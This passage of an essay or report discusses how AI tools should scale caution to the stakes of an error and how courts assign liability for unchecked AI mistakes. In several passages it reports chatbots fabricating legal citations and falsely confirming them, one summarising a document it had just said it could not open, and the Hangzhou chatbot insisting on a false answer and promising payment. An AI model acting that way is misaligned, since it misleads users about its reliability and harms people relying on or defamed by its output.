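Advice to see a professional has survived much better than disclaimers like "I am not a doctor." Flathers and colleagues found it in 85% of all answers, and in 95% of answers to patients and people caring for them. It is also more useful than those disclaimers because it tells people what to do. But when nearly every answer includes it, it can't show which problems are urgent. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting them seems more valuable than including them in every answer.

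### One text box for trivial and grave questions

Someone can type "Is the Thai place open on Monday?" and "Does its satay contain peanuts?" into the same text box, but only a wrong answer to the second could kill a person with a peanut allergy.

A tool can try to infer the stakes before it answers. A small, fast model could look for signs of danger in the topic (a drug, a symptom, an allergen), in the person (a child, a pregnancy, a medicine mentioned last week) and in what they plan to do (take a second dose tonight). The tool could then answer normally, ask one question first or put emergency advice at the top. For the satay, it should tell the user to ask the kitchen, no matter how many reviewers say the dish is safe.

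Google already shows AI summaries more often for some topics than others. Xu and colleagues found them on 7.5% of political searches and 26.6% of health searches, compared with 13.7% overall. Google may be taking more care over the content of health summaries instead of limiting their number, since the cited pages supported 94.8% of their claims, the highest share for any topic. However, that figure comes from only 74 summaries.

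Some wrong guesses are merely funny. Mehta (2026) reports in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that when someone searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me", Google's summary replied as if they were flirting with it.

Wrong guesses about health are more serious. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's summaries had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists recommend. The summaries had also given normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex. Google stopped showing summaries for some of the liver questions, but the Guardian found that slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still produced them. Blocking specific phrases won't catch every way people word a question.

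The danger often depends on who the advice is for as well as on the topic. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 100 real health conversations from each of four countries and classed 128 of the 400 as high-risk. In 56 of those 128, ChatGPT went beyond what it could safely handle without referring the user to a professional, or failed to direct the user to urgent care in a probable emergency. Some advice was dangerous only because it concerned someone especially vulnerable, such as an infant.

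A tool that has information about the user may still not use it well. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran more than 2,600 Google searches from child accounts and found that the AI answers mishandled questions from children in a mental health crisis. Google disputes the report, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026).

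Chatbots adjust their answers to who seems to be asking, and this can go wrong in both directions. Flathers and colleagues described the same cases in a clinician's shorthand, in a relative's plain English and in a patient's hasty typing. When the case was in shorthand, the chatbots advised consulting a professional only 66% of the time, and they gave specific doses much more often than for the other versions. A patient without medical training who copies the shorthand from their medical notes might therefore get an answer suited to a doctor.

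Patients may miss useful information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. The models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients when asked an open question about treatment. The three versions differed in both role and writing style, so the study can't show which of these differences the models responded to.

Users also can't judge the stakes and then apply one level of trust to everything, because the better tool can vary by topic. In *Can you trust AI?*, the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools and found risky advice among the answers. Google's search summaries did better than its Gemini chatbot on law and health, but worse on money, consumer rights and travel.

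Providers also get little feedback on wrong guesses about health. A diner who finds the restaurant closed knows the summary was wrong, but a patient may never connect a bleed with an answer from last week. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that no record of such harm exists outside the platform and that users have no way to report it.

### Agents that send and buy

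Personal agents can send emails, book tables and buy things through the user's own accounts. The topic of a task is a poor guide to its danger. A draft about chemotherapy does no harm while it stays unsent, but an agent can't take back a joke about a colleague once it has sent it to them.

It makes more sense to sort an agent's actions by how easily the user can reverse them. The agent can read and draft without asking. It can add a calendar entry or move a file if it keeps a log and offers an undo button. Before it deletes something for good, pays a non-refundable deposit or writes to someone new, it should show a preview with the details most likely to be wrong, such as the recipient, the amount, the date and the city.

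An agent booking a table for six might choose the restaurant in the wrong city. If the user can cancel for free until Sunday evening, the agent can book immediately and send a reminder on Saturday with the address and the cancellation deadline. If the restaurant takes a $200 deposit, the agent should ask the user before booking.

Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying an email or keeping deleted files for a month. They can also pay for reversibility, but it isn't always worth the price. If an agent gets 5% of $300 train bookings wrong, the average loss is $15 per booking, so paying $20 more for a refundable ticket would cost more than it saves. It would be better for the agent to ask the user a quick question before booking.

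Users also can't undo an action they don't know about. An agent might archive a letter from the landlord, which the user could restore in a second if they knew it existed. Small actions can also add up. Fifty mistaken purchases of $8 each might all fall below the limit for asking permission, so the agent needs a limit on total spending and a short daily list of what it has done. These measures also keep permission requests rare, so users are more likely to read them.

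### The argument over friction

Friction can protect people whom the tool can't distinguish from other users. Someone asking about a painkiller may take warfarin, and someone asking about a bridge may be thinking of suicide. At $20 an hour, adding a five-second step to a million searches a day would take about $28,000 worth of users' time. If the step reliably prevented one serious injury a day, many people would consider that worthwhile, so lost time alone is a weak argument against friction.

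The better argument against frequent warnings is that people stop paying attention to them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous. A cautious tool interrupts 20,000 requests, including 95 of the dangerous ones, while a selective tool interrupts 500, including 70. The cautious tool protects more people only if its users heed warnings at least 74% as often as the selective tool's users do. That seems unlikely, because only one in 210 of its warnings would be justified, compared with one in seven of the selective tool's.

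But the selective tool fails to warn 30 people in danger, while the cautious one fails to warn only five. Providers should reduce that risk through the answer itself, because this doesn't depend on anyone heeding a warning. An answer about painkillers can begin with a list of people who shouldn't take them, which healthy readers can skip in a second.

Six factors help designers decide how much checking to ask of users. The last row of the table lists the resulting measures.

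| Factor | Restaurant summary | Writing aid | General chatbot | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a wasted trip, rarely an allergic reaction | Usually an awkward sentence | Anything from nothing to death | Lost money or a damaging message |
| Reversibility | The diner can eat elsewhere | High until the user sends the text | Depends on what the user does with the answer | High for a free booking, low for a sent email |
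| Ease of detection | Easy if the address is visible | Easy if the edits are visible | Often hard without expertise | Easy in a preview, hard later without a log |
| Who bears the loss | The diner or the restaurant's owner | Mostly the writer | The user or someone in their care | The user and the people the agent contacts |
| User competence | Enough to phone and ask | High, since users know what they meant | Often low, which is why they asked | High on their own wishes, lower on booking conditions |
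| Volume | Very high | Dozens of edits per document | Very high | Few major actions, many small ones |
| Suitable measures | City and distance beside the hours, with a cue for shared names | Visible edits and undo | Normal answers by default, with a question or specific warning when there are signs of danger | Undo and a daily list, with a preview before anything irreversible |

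## Who is legally answerable for an unchecked error

Providers tell users in their terms of use to check every answer, but courts decide how much that instruction counts when an unchecked error does harm. So far, courts have been strict with professionals who vouch for AI output and with companies that put a chatbot on their own website. Courts disagree about the providers of general tools, partly because the cases involved different harms and different areas of law.

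### Lawyers who file invented cases

In Mata v. Avianca (2023), two New York lawyers representing a passenger in a suit against an airline filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. The other signed the brief without looking up the citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. He did not object to lawyers using AI tools, but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

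Lawyers were responsible for checking their filings before chatbots existed. Under US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, no matter who or what wrote the draft. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on AI allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result.

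England's High Court took the same view in Ayinde (2025), where a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim. In a second case heard alongside it, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI tools. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that serious offenders could face contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such filings, so the duty doesn't fall only on the lawyer who signs.

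Believing that the software has already checked the output is no defence. In 2026, a court sanctioned an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm over invented citations that the lawyer had wrongly believed the tool had verified.

By spring 2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 1,000 decisions involving material invented by AI, so the threat of sanctions hasn't solved the problem, even though checking whether a case exists takes only a minute or two. The total isn't evidence that lawyers have become more or less careful, because many of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, and far more people now use these tools than in 2023.

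A doctor who sends the ibuprofen draft would probably be in a similar position. The patient could sue for negligence, and a court would ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done before sending it.

### Companies that put a chatbot on their website

Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) began when Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website with the real policy, which didn't let passengers claim the discount after travelling.

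An airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and that he could have found the right information through a link the chatbot provided. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it deals directly with a user who could have caught the error with one click.

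In May 2026, a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result without requiring carelessness. Someone had asked the chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website whether the clinic's two managing directors, known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. In reply to further questions, it said they held two specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the clinic's website had never suggested otherwise.

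Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its answers. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical tool under the clinic's control. It pointed out that, after the association complained, the clinic had quickly stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist".

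The court added that the clinic would have lost even if the law had required a breach of duty. Patients considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the clinic should have prevented false answers before launching the chatbot. A use-error analysis would have recommended something similar. The court left open whether a company is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

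Finally, the clinic argued that consumers know AI answers need checking and would also read the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The court held that consumers do not generally know AI answers need checking, and that many place special trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It also doubted that the clinic would have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

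The court cited no research for its claim about consumers, and the survey by Warren and colleagues is evidence against it, since most of the regular AI users surveyed had recently come across wrong answers. But the court's conclusion doesn't depend on this doubtful claim, because people can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still not check a particular answer.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The German decision may still be overturned. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final in June 2026, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

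### Google's links and the Munich judgment

Air Canada and the clinic had published false statements about their own businesses. Google's search summaries describe other businesses, and on 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled on two that had connected a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary with fraud.

In January 2026, someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The first summary began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do about it. A second search six days later produced a similar answer. The first source under both summaries was a law firm's article about a different company, and the article didn't mention the publishers. The AI had merged separate businesses, as in the examples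 of the restaurant and the bakery, but this time the summaries said one of them cheated its customers.

The publishers' lawyer emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the disputed summaries had disappeared, and a newer one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

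German law distinguishes between someone who directly infringes another's rights and someone who only contributes to an infringement. The Federal Court of Justice had put ordinary search engines in the second group. Their operators had to act only when somebody notified them of an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without search engines and the operators couldn't investigate every page they listed.

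The Munich court put the AI summaries in the first group because they had their own wording and structure and, above all, contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could also check them, at least by comparing each summary with its sources, and people didn't need them to use the internet. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would have no adequate remedy, because they couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages for accusations those owners had never made. For the same reasons, the court refused Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's content.

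Google argued at the hearing that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but didn't think it mattered, because being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, which can be liable for a false headline on the front page even if the article inside corrects it. A summary that makes sense on its own, with no sign that it might be unreliable, likewise gives readers no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

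This last point is hard for any provider to answer. A search summary saves time only because people don't read the pages behind it, so Google was relying in court on users reading those pages, which would remove most of the product's advantage. The experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that people usually skip this check anyway.

A clearer warning might have weakened the court's reasoning, though perhaps not enough to change the result. Google's English summaries carry a notice about mistakes, but the judgment mentions only a heading identifying the text as an AI overview, the link icons, and a three-dot menu with further explanations. A visible warning would have contradicted the finding that nothing suggested unreliability, but the court also held that the accusations were Google's own statements and that readers' ability to check those statements doesn't excuse them.

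Two of the publishers' claims failed. They objected to a statement that they worked with a debt collection agency, but the court didn't think this damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement didn't cover it. They also wanted to ban the allegation that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a disreputable way. Neither summary contained that allegation. Readers might have inferred it, but the court held that free speech protects an opinion that readers form on their own.

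For the statements it did ban, the court threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and it ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs. It didn't award damages. The official German text, LG München I (2026), states that this kind of order doesn't depend on fault. Under German law, the publishers would normally have to prove at least negligence to get damages.

The judgment is also only preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes a statement in which Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify".

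Other German courts have divided on the issue. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* groups the Munich ruling with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging on liability. The Frankfurt decision is weaker support than the others. PPC Land reports that the court accepted that Google could be liable in principle but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

A Berlin court took the opposite view four days after the Munich judgment. It rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the summaries come from other people's websites and that Google only provided the technical framework (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). Users may understand where the summaries come from, but that doesn't tell them that those websites never made the accusation.

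### Warnings that helped the provider

In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia gave much more weight to warnings. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document, and it replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway, which falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl sat on the organisation's board, already knew about the lawsuit, and established within about 90 minutes that the summary was false.

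Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost before trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the court's three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the document, OpenAI had warned repeatedly that its output could be wrong, and Riehl didn't in fact believe the accusation.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even negligent. As a public figure on gun rights, he would also have had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
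- Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

The warnings mattered to the first ground because they affected how a reader would understand the output, and to the second because they were among OpenAI's precautions. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was negligent. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The court relied on evidence from OpenAI's expert, which Walters hadn't tried to rebut, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

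In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman says the case was too weak to reveal much about future ones, and that if disclaimers alone could defeat defamation claims, there would be no point in bringing any more. The court didn't have to decide whether disclaimers alone were enough, because Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. If he had believed the accusation and published it, a court would have had to decide whether a general notice can stop a reasonable person from taking a specific accusation of theft as fact.

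Goldman also points out that if courts judge a provider's negligence against industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI partly sets its own standard. A claimant would do better to name a specific precaution that OpenAI could have taken, such as refusing to summarise a document that ChatGPT had just said it couldn't open.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also ruled for the provider, in a case brought by a user. In June 2025, a man looking up universities for a sibling asked a chatbot about a campus and got false information. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that it was right. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that it also promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. It acknowledged the mistake only after he provided the university's official admissions documents. He then sued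 the developer for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, it classified AI-generated content as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused real harm. The developer had displayed warnings and taken measures to make answers more reliable, and the court found no fault. It also didn't hold the developer to the chatbot's promise. Liang notes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

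### Why the results differ

| Case | Who was affected | What the reader saw | Did liability require fault? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | The user | A wrong answer on the airline's own website, with a link to the right one | Yes | Damages |
| Hamm | Consumers in general | A confident answer on the clinic's own website | No | Order to stop |
| Munich | Two companies that were not using the tool | A self-contained summary with links | No | Preliminary order to stop |
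| Walters | A person who was not using the tool | A false summary after repeated warnings | Yes | Claim dismissed |
| Hangzhou | The user | A false answer with warnings | Yes | Claim dismissed |

The outcomes differ largely because some claims require proof of fault and others don't. A provider can use its warnings and safeguards as evidence of care, but that evidence is irrelevant where liability doesn't depend on fault. Courts also find it easier to order a company to stop repeating a falsehood than to award damages for one, because the order requires little of a company that has already fixed the problem. Moffatt had to prove fault and still won, but he had lost a definite sum of money, and the airline could have checked its chatbot against its own policy. Walters and the user in Hangzhou showed no comparable loss.

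Who suffers the harm also matters. A notice under an answer gives the user a chance to protect themselves, but it can't protect a publisher that never saw the answer and doesn't know who did. Walters was in the same position, but luckily the only known reader didn't believe the accusation.

The courts also assumed different readers. The Georgia court considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. The Munich court considered how a reasonable member of the public would understand the text, and compared people who read only the summary with people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A provider is less likely to be liable when the court assumes a reader who is better at checking.

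The publishers might have done better than Walters even in a court that required proof of negligence, because they had complained to Google and a similar summary appeared eight days later. After a specific complaint, a provider can't claim it had no reason to check that answer. The Munich court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only with such a complaint, but held that after receiving one, Google can't limit its check to obvious violations.

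This might not help the owner of Anna Mae's bakery. Saying that a bakery is about to close doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and the Munich publishers lost their challenge to the statement about the debt collection agency because it didn't damage their reputation enough. She would probably need a different legal basis, such as a rule against false statements that harm a business. In many American states, she would have to prove that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

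### When a warning does not excuse the design

Defamation law protects reputations. If a wrong answer injures someone, they may instead be able to sue under product liability law, which looks at how the maker designed the product.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. If the maker could reasonably have removed the danger, a warning that leaves much of it in place isn't enough. Medical device standards also put safer design before warnings, for reasons similar to those in the Restatement's commentary. States differ in how closely they follow the Restatement.

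A patient's lawyer could argue that the drafting tool should have included the drug-interaction rule. The danger was foreseeable, the rule is cheap, and hospitals already use similar ones to check prescriptions. If the provider relied instead on a notice telling doctors to check, the notice alone wouldn't defeat the claim. The provider could still win by showing that the rule would have made the tool much worse, for example by blocking many harmless drafts.

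The provider could also argue that the sentence about ibuprofen isn't a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. A US appeals court held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product. An AI answer resembles both a book and a chart, since it is text that people often use as a tool.

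American courts haven't settled who is liable for an unchecked error. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The judge's distinction would still help someone suing over an unchecked error, who could argue that the tool should have included a drug check instead of objecting to a false sentence.

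EU Directive 2024/2853 settles part of the question. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't treat information itself as a product, so a provider might argue that a false answer is only information. The injured person would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it.

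A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. Under the directive's preamble, this includes some misuse, such as losing concentration while using a machine. A doctor who skims the sixtieth draft of the day looks much like that machine's operator. The preamble also rules out using a warning to make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules, which will probably include the AI Act's duties on human oversight once they apply.

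A company can't use its terms of service to escape this liability. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used for work. The patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen could therefore claim, but the diner who wastes petrol driving to a closed restaurant could not. Nor could the Munich publishers, because they are companies and the damage was to their reputation. The law is therefore strictest about injuries, where relying on a final human check is most dangerous.

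### Dividing the fault between user and maker

A court can find both that the user should have paid attention and that the maker should have expected them not to. In Benavides v. Tesla (2025), a Miami jury divided the fault between driver and maker by percentage. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida looked away from the road to find a phone he had dropped. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

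Tesla blamed the driver alone, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and because Tesla told drivers to stay attentive. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to make sure they were watching, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

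The jury set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of it, about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

A jury doesn't give detailed reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict which arguments persuaded it. The verdict also doesn't establish a rule for chatbots, and a doctor checking a draft has more time than a driver, who has only seconds to react. But the jury clearly didn't accept that a user's inattention frees the maker from responsibility, even when the maker has told users to pay attention and the user is mostly at fault.

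How the fault is divided can matter less in Europe. Suppose the ibuprofen reply causes $300,000 in harm, and a court blames the doctor for two thirds of it and a defect in the drafting tool for one third. If the court divides the compensation as in Benavides, the provider pays the patient $100,000. Under the EU directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person, so the patient could claim the full $300,000 from the provider. The provider could then try to recover part of it from the doctor or the hospital. It could ask for a reduction only if the patient was also at fault, for example by ignoring a pharmacist who told her not to take the tablets.

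## How much checking can fairly be asked of users

Some providers' terms leave all the checking to the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms for AI coding tools, notes that GitHub makes users fully responsible for its assistant's suggestions, while Replit accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of content on its service. Taken literally, such terms can have absurd results. If a chatbot kept defaming a public figure, the users who received the false answers would be liable, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out. But if users had no duty to check, a lawyer could file a brief without opening any of the cases it cites.

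### No duty without the ability

The capacity argument for shifting the burden to makers is short:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. Some users cannot detect some errors in AI output.
3. Those users therefore have no duty to detect those errors.

Philosophers abbreviate the first premise to "ought implies can", and most people accept it. The second depends on what counts as being able. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that someone overseeing an AI system is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation and are in control of their own actions. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks that power. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars can be so dull that a normal person can't help losing attention, and they then lack control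 of their own actions.

A patient on warfarin who doesn't know it interacts with ibuprofen can't spot the mistake in "You can take ibuprofen," but a doctor can. Most doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed planted errors, but one corrected them all, so the errors were detectable. For a single draft, therefore, being unable to detect the error excuses the patient but not the doctor.

Defenders of the user's duty to check can reply that people who can't check an answer can still decline to rely on it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, quotes a legal services partner who would not use AI for legal research until its maker committed to keeping it up to date with parliamentary reports. Far more people can meet a duty to check an answer or not rely on it than a duty to check every answer.

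People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the subject, so they may not realise that an answer needs checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they didn't check output at all, and missing expertise seemed to explain most failures to check. Some people also lack the means to check. *Alignment Debt* (2025) found that users with poor internet connections checked slightly less, probably because checking needs the same connection, but the difference was too small to prove much.

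Employees may not be free to decline, either. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and they could also reject everything it offered. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People offered one action felt less responsible than the others, but those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six.

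If two buttons are enough to make people feel responsible, a designer could make them feel that way even when they aren't, by adding a "reject" button that nobody has time to use. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as Hackney (2014) explains in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*. One way is to make the person who can prevent a loss most cheaply pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent it. *AI and the law* (2024) calls this person the least-cost avoider. By this reasoning, if makers can prevent AI errors more cheaply than users can, makers should bear the losses.

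That second premise has some support. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several analyses which found that AI developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. Operators can do less to prevent harm as a system becomes more autonomous, or as its developer comes to know much more about it than they do.

The maker of a tool can prevent some errors at lower cost than its users can, but not all of them. Suppose a drug-interaction rule costs $50,000 a year and covers a million drafts, or five cents per draft. If a doctor paid $120 an hour spends 20 seconds looking up the patient's medicines instead, that costs 67 cents, so the maker can prevent the error at lower cost. But if an email assistant can't tell which of two Johns should receive a message, the sender can settle it in a second. By this argument, the maker should be responsible for some errors and users for others.

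In a later article, *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a slightly different test, based on who is in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and then act on the comparison. This version favours users more often, because a provider can study thousands of errors, whereas a doctor sees only a few and misses some of those.

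It can also be unfair to assign checking to whoever can do it with the least effort. The owner of Anna Mae's could spend a minute every morning searching for her bakery's name, and that might be the easiest way to catch a false closing notice. But she didn't choose the tool and gains nothing from its mistake, so it would be unfair to make her responsible for checking it. Calabresi treated justice as a constraint on the economic goal, and this case shows why that constraint is necessary.

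### The person nearest the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people deserve blame only to the extent that they had control. In an automated system, the person nearest an accident tends to get more blame than they deserve, because they are the easiest to see but often had less control than the designers and managers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who becomes a "moral crumple zone" absorbs blame and protects the technology instead.

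Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the tank that operators used as a guide stayed full. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, but early headlines blamed human error.

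In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

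Elish accepts that operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, and that it's reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The lawsuits and headlines focused on the machine. Its operators could learn of the overdoses only from patients who reported pain.

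The difference puts people who check AI drafts at a disadvantage. The ibuprofen sentence is on the screen in plain words, so afterwards it will seem that any competent doctor should have caught it.

Elish chose a few famous cases, which can't show how often blame is misplaced. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 199 American mock jurors. Each juror considered two cases, such as a fake kidnapping or a harmful weight-loss plan, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. After the researchers explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, the jurors divided the fault again.

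About 36% of the jurors had blamed the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, some of it went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is wide because the AI's share had to go to someone, and dividing it evenly would also have raised the user's share. The experiment does show that the company won't necessarily take on all of the AI's share. In places where a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation, a small shift in blame could leave the victim with none.

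Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, expect something similar in British hospitals, because a patient can sue a doctor more easily than prove a defect in software. They suggest that the AI predict the results of each treatment, rather than recommend one such as insulin, and that the doctor and patient choose. Doctors could then more reasonably accept liability, because they would understand the decision and have made it themselves.

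The argument shows that operators' share of the blame should match their share of the control, not that they are blameless. Their share of the control is hard to estimate but seldom 100%.

### When a human check makes a bad tool look safe

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, looked at 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight. His argument runs as follows:

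1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. Such rules therefore make flawed tools look safe, and move the blame from the officials who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, but according to Green, he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have done better, but they hadn't made the decision to buy the system.

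In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and the court's worries about its accuracy remain if it may.

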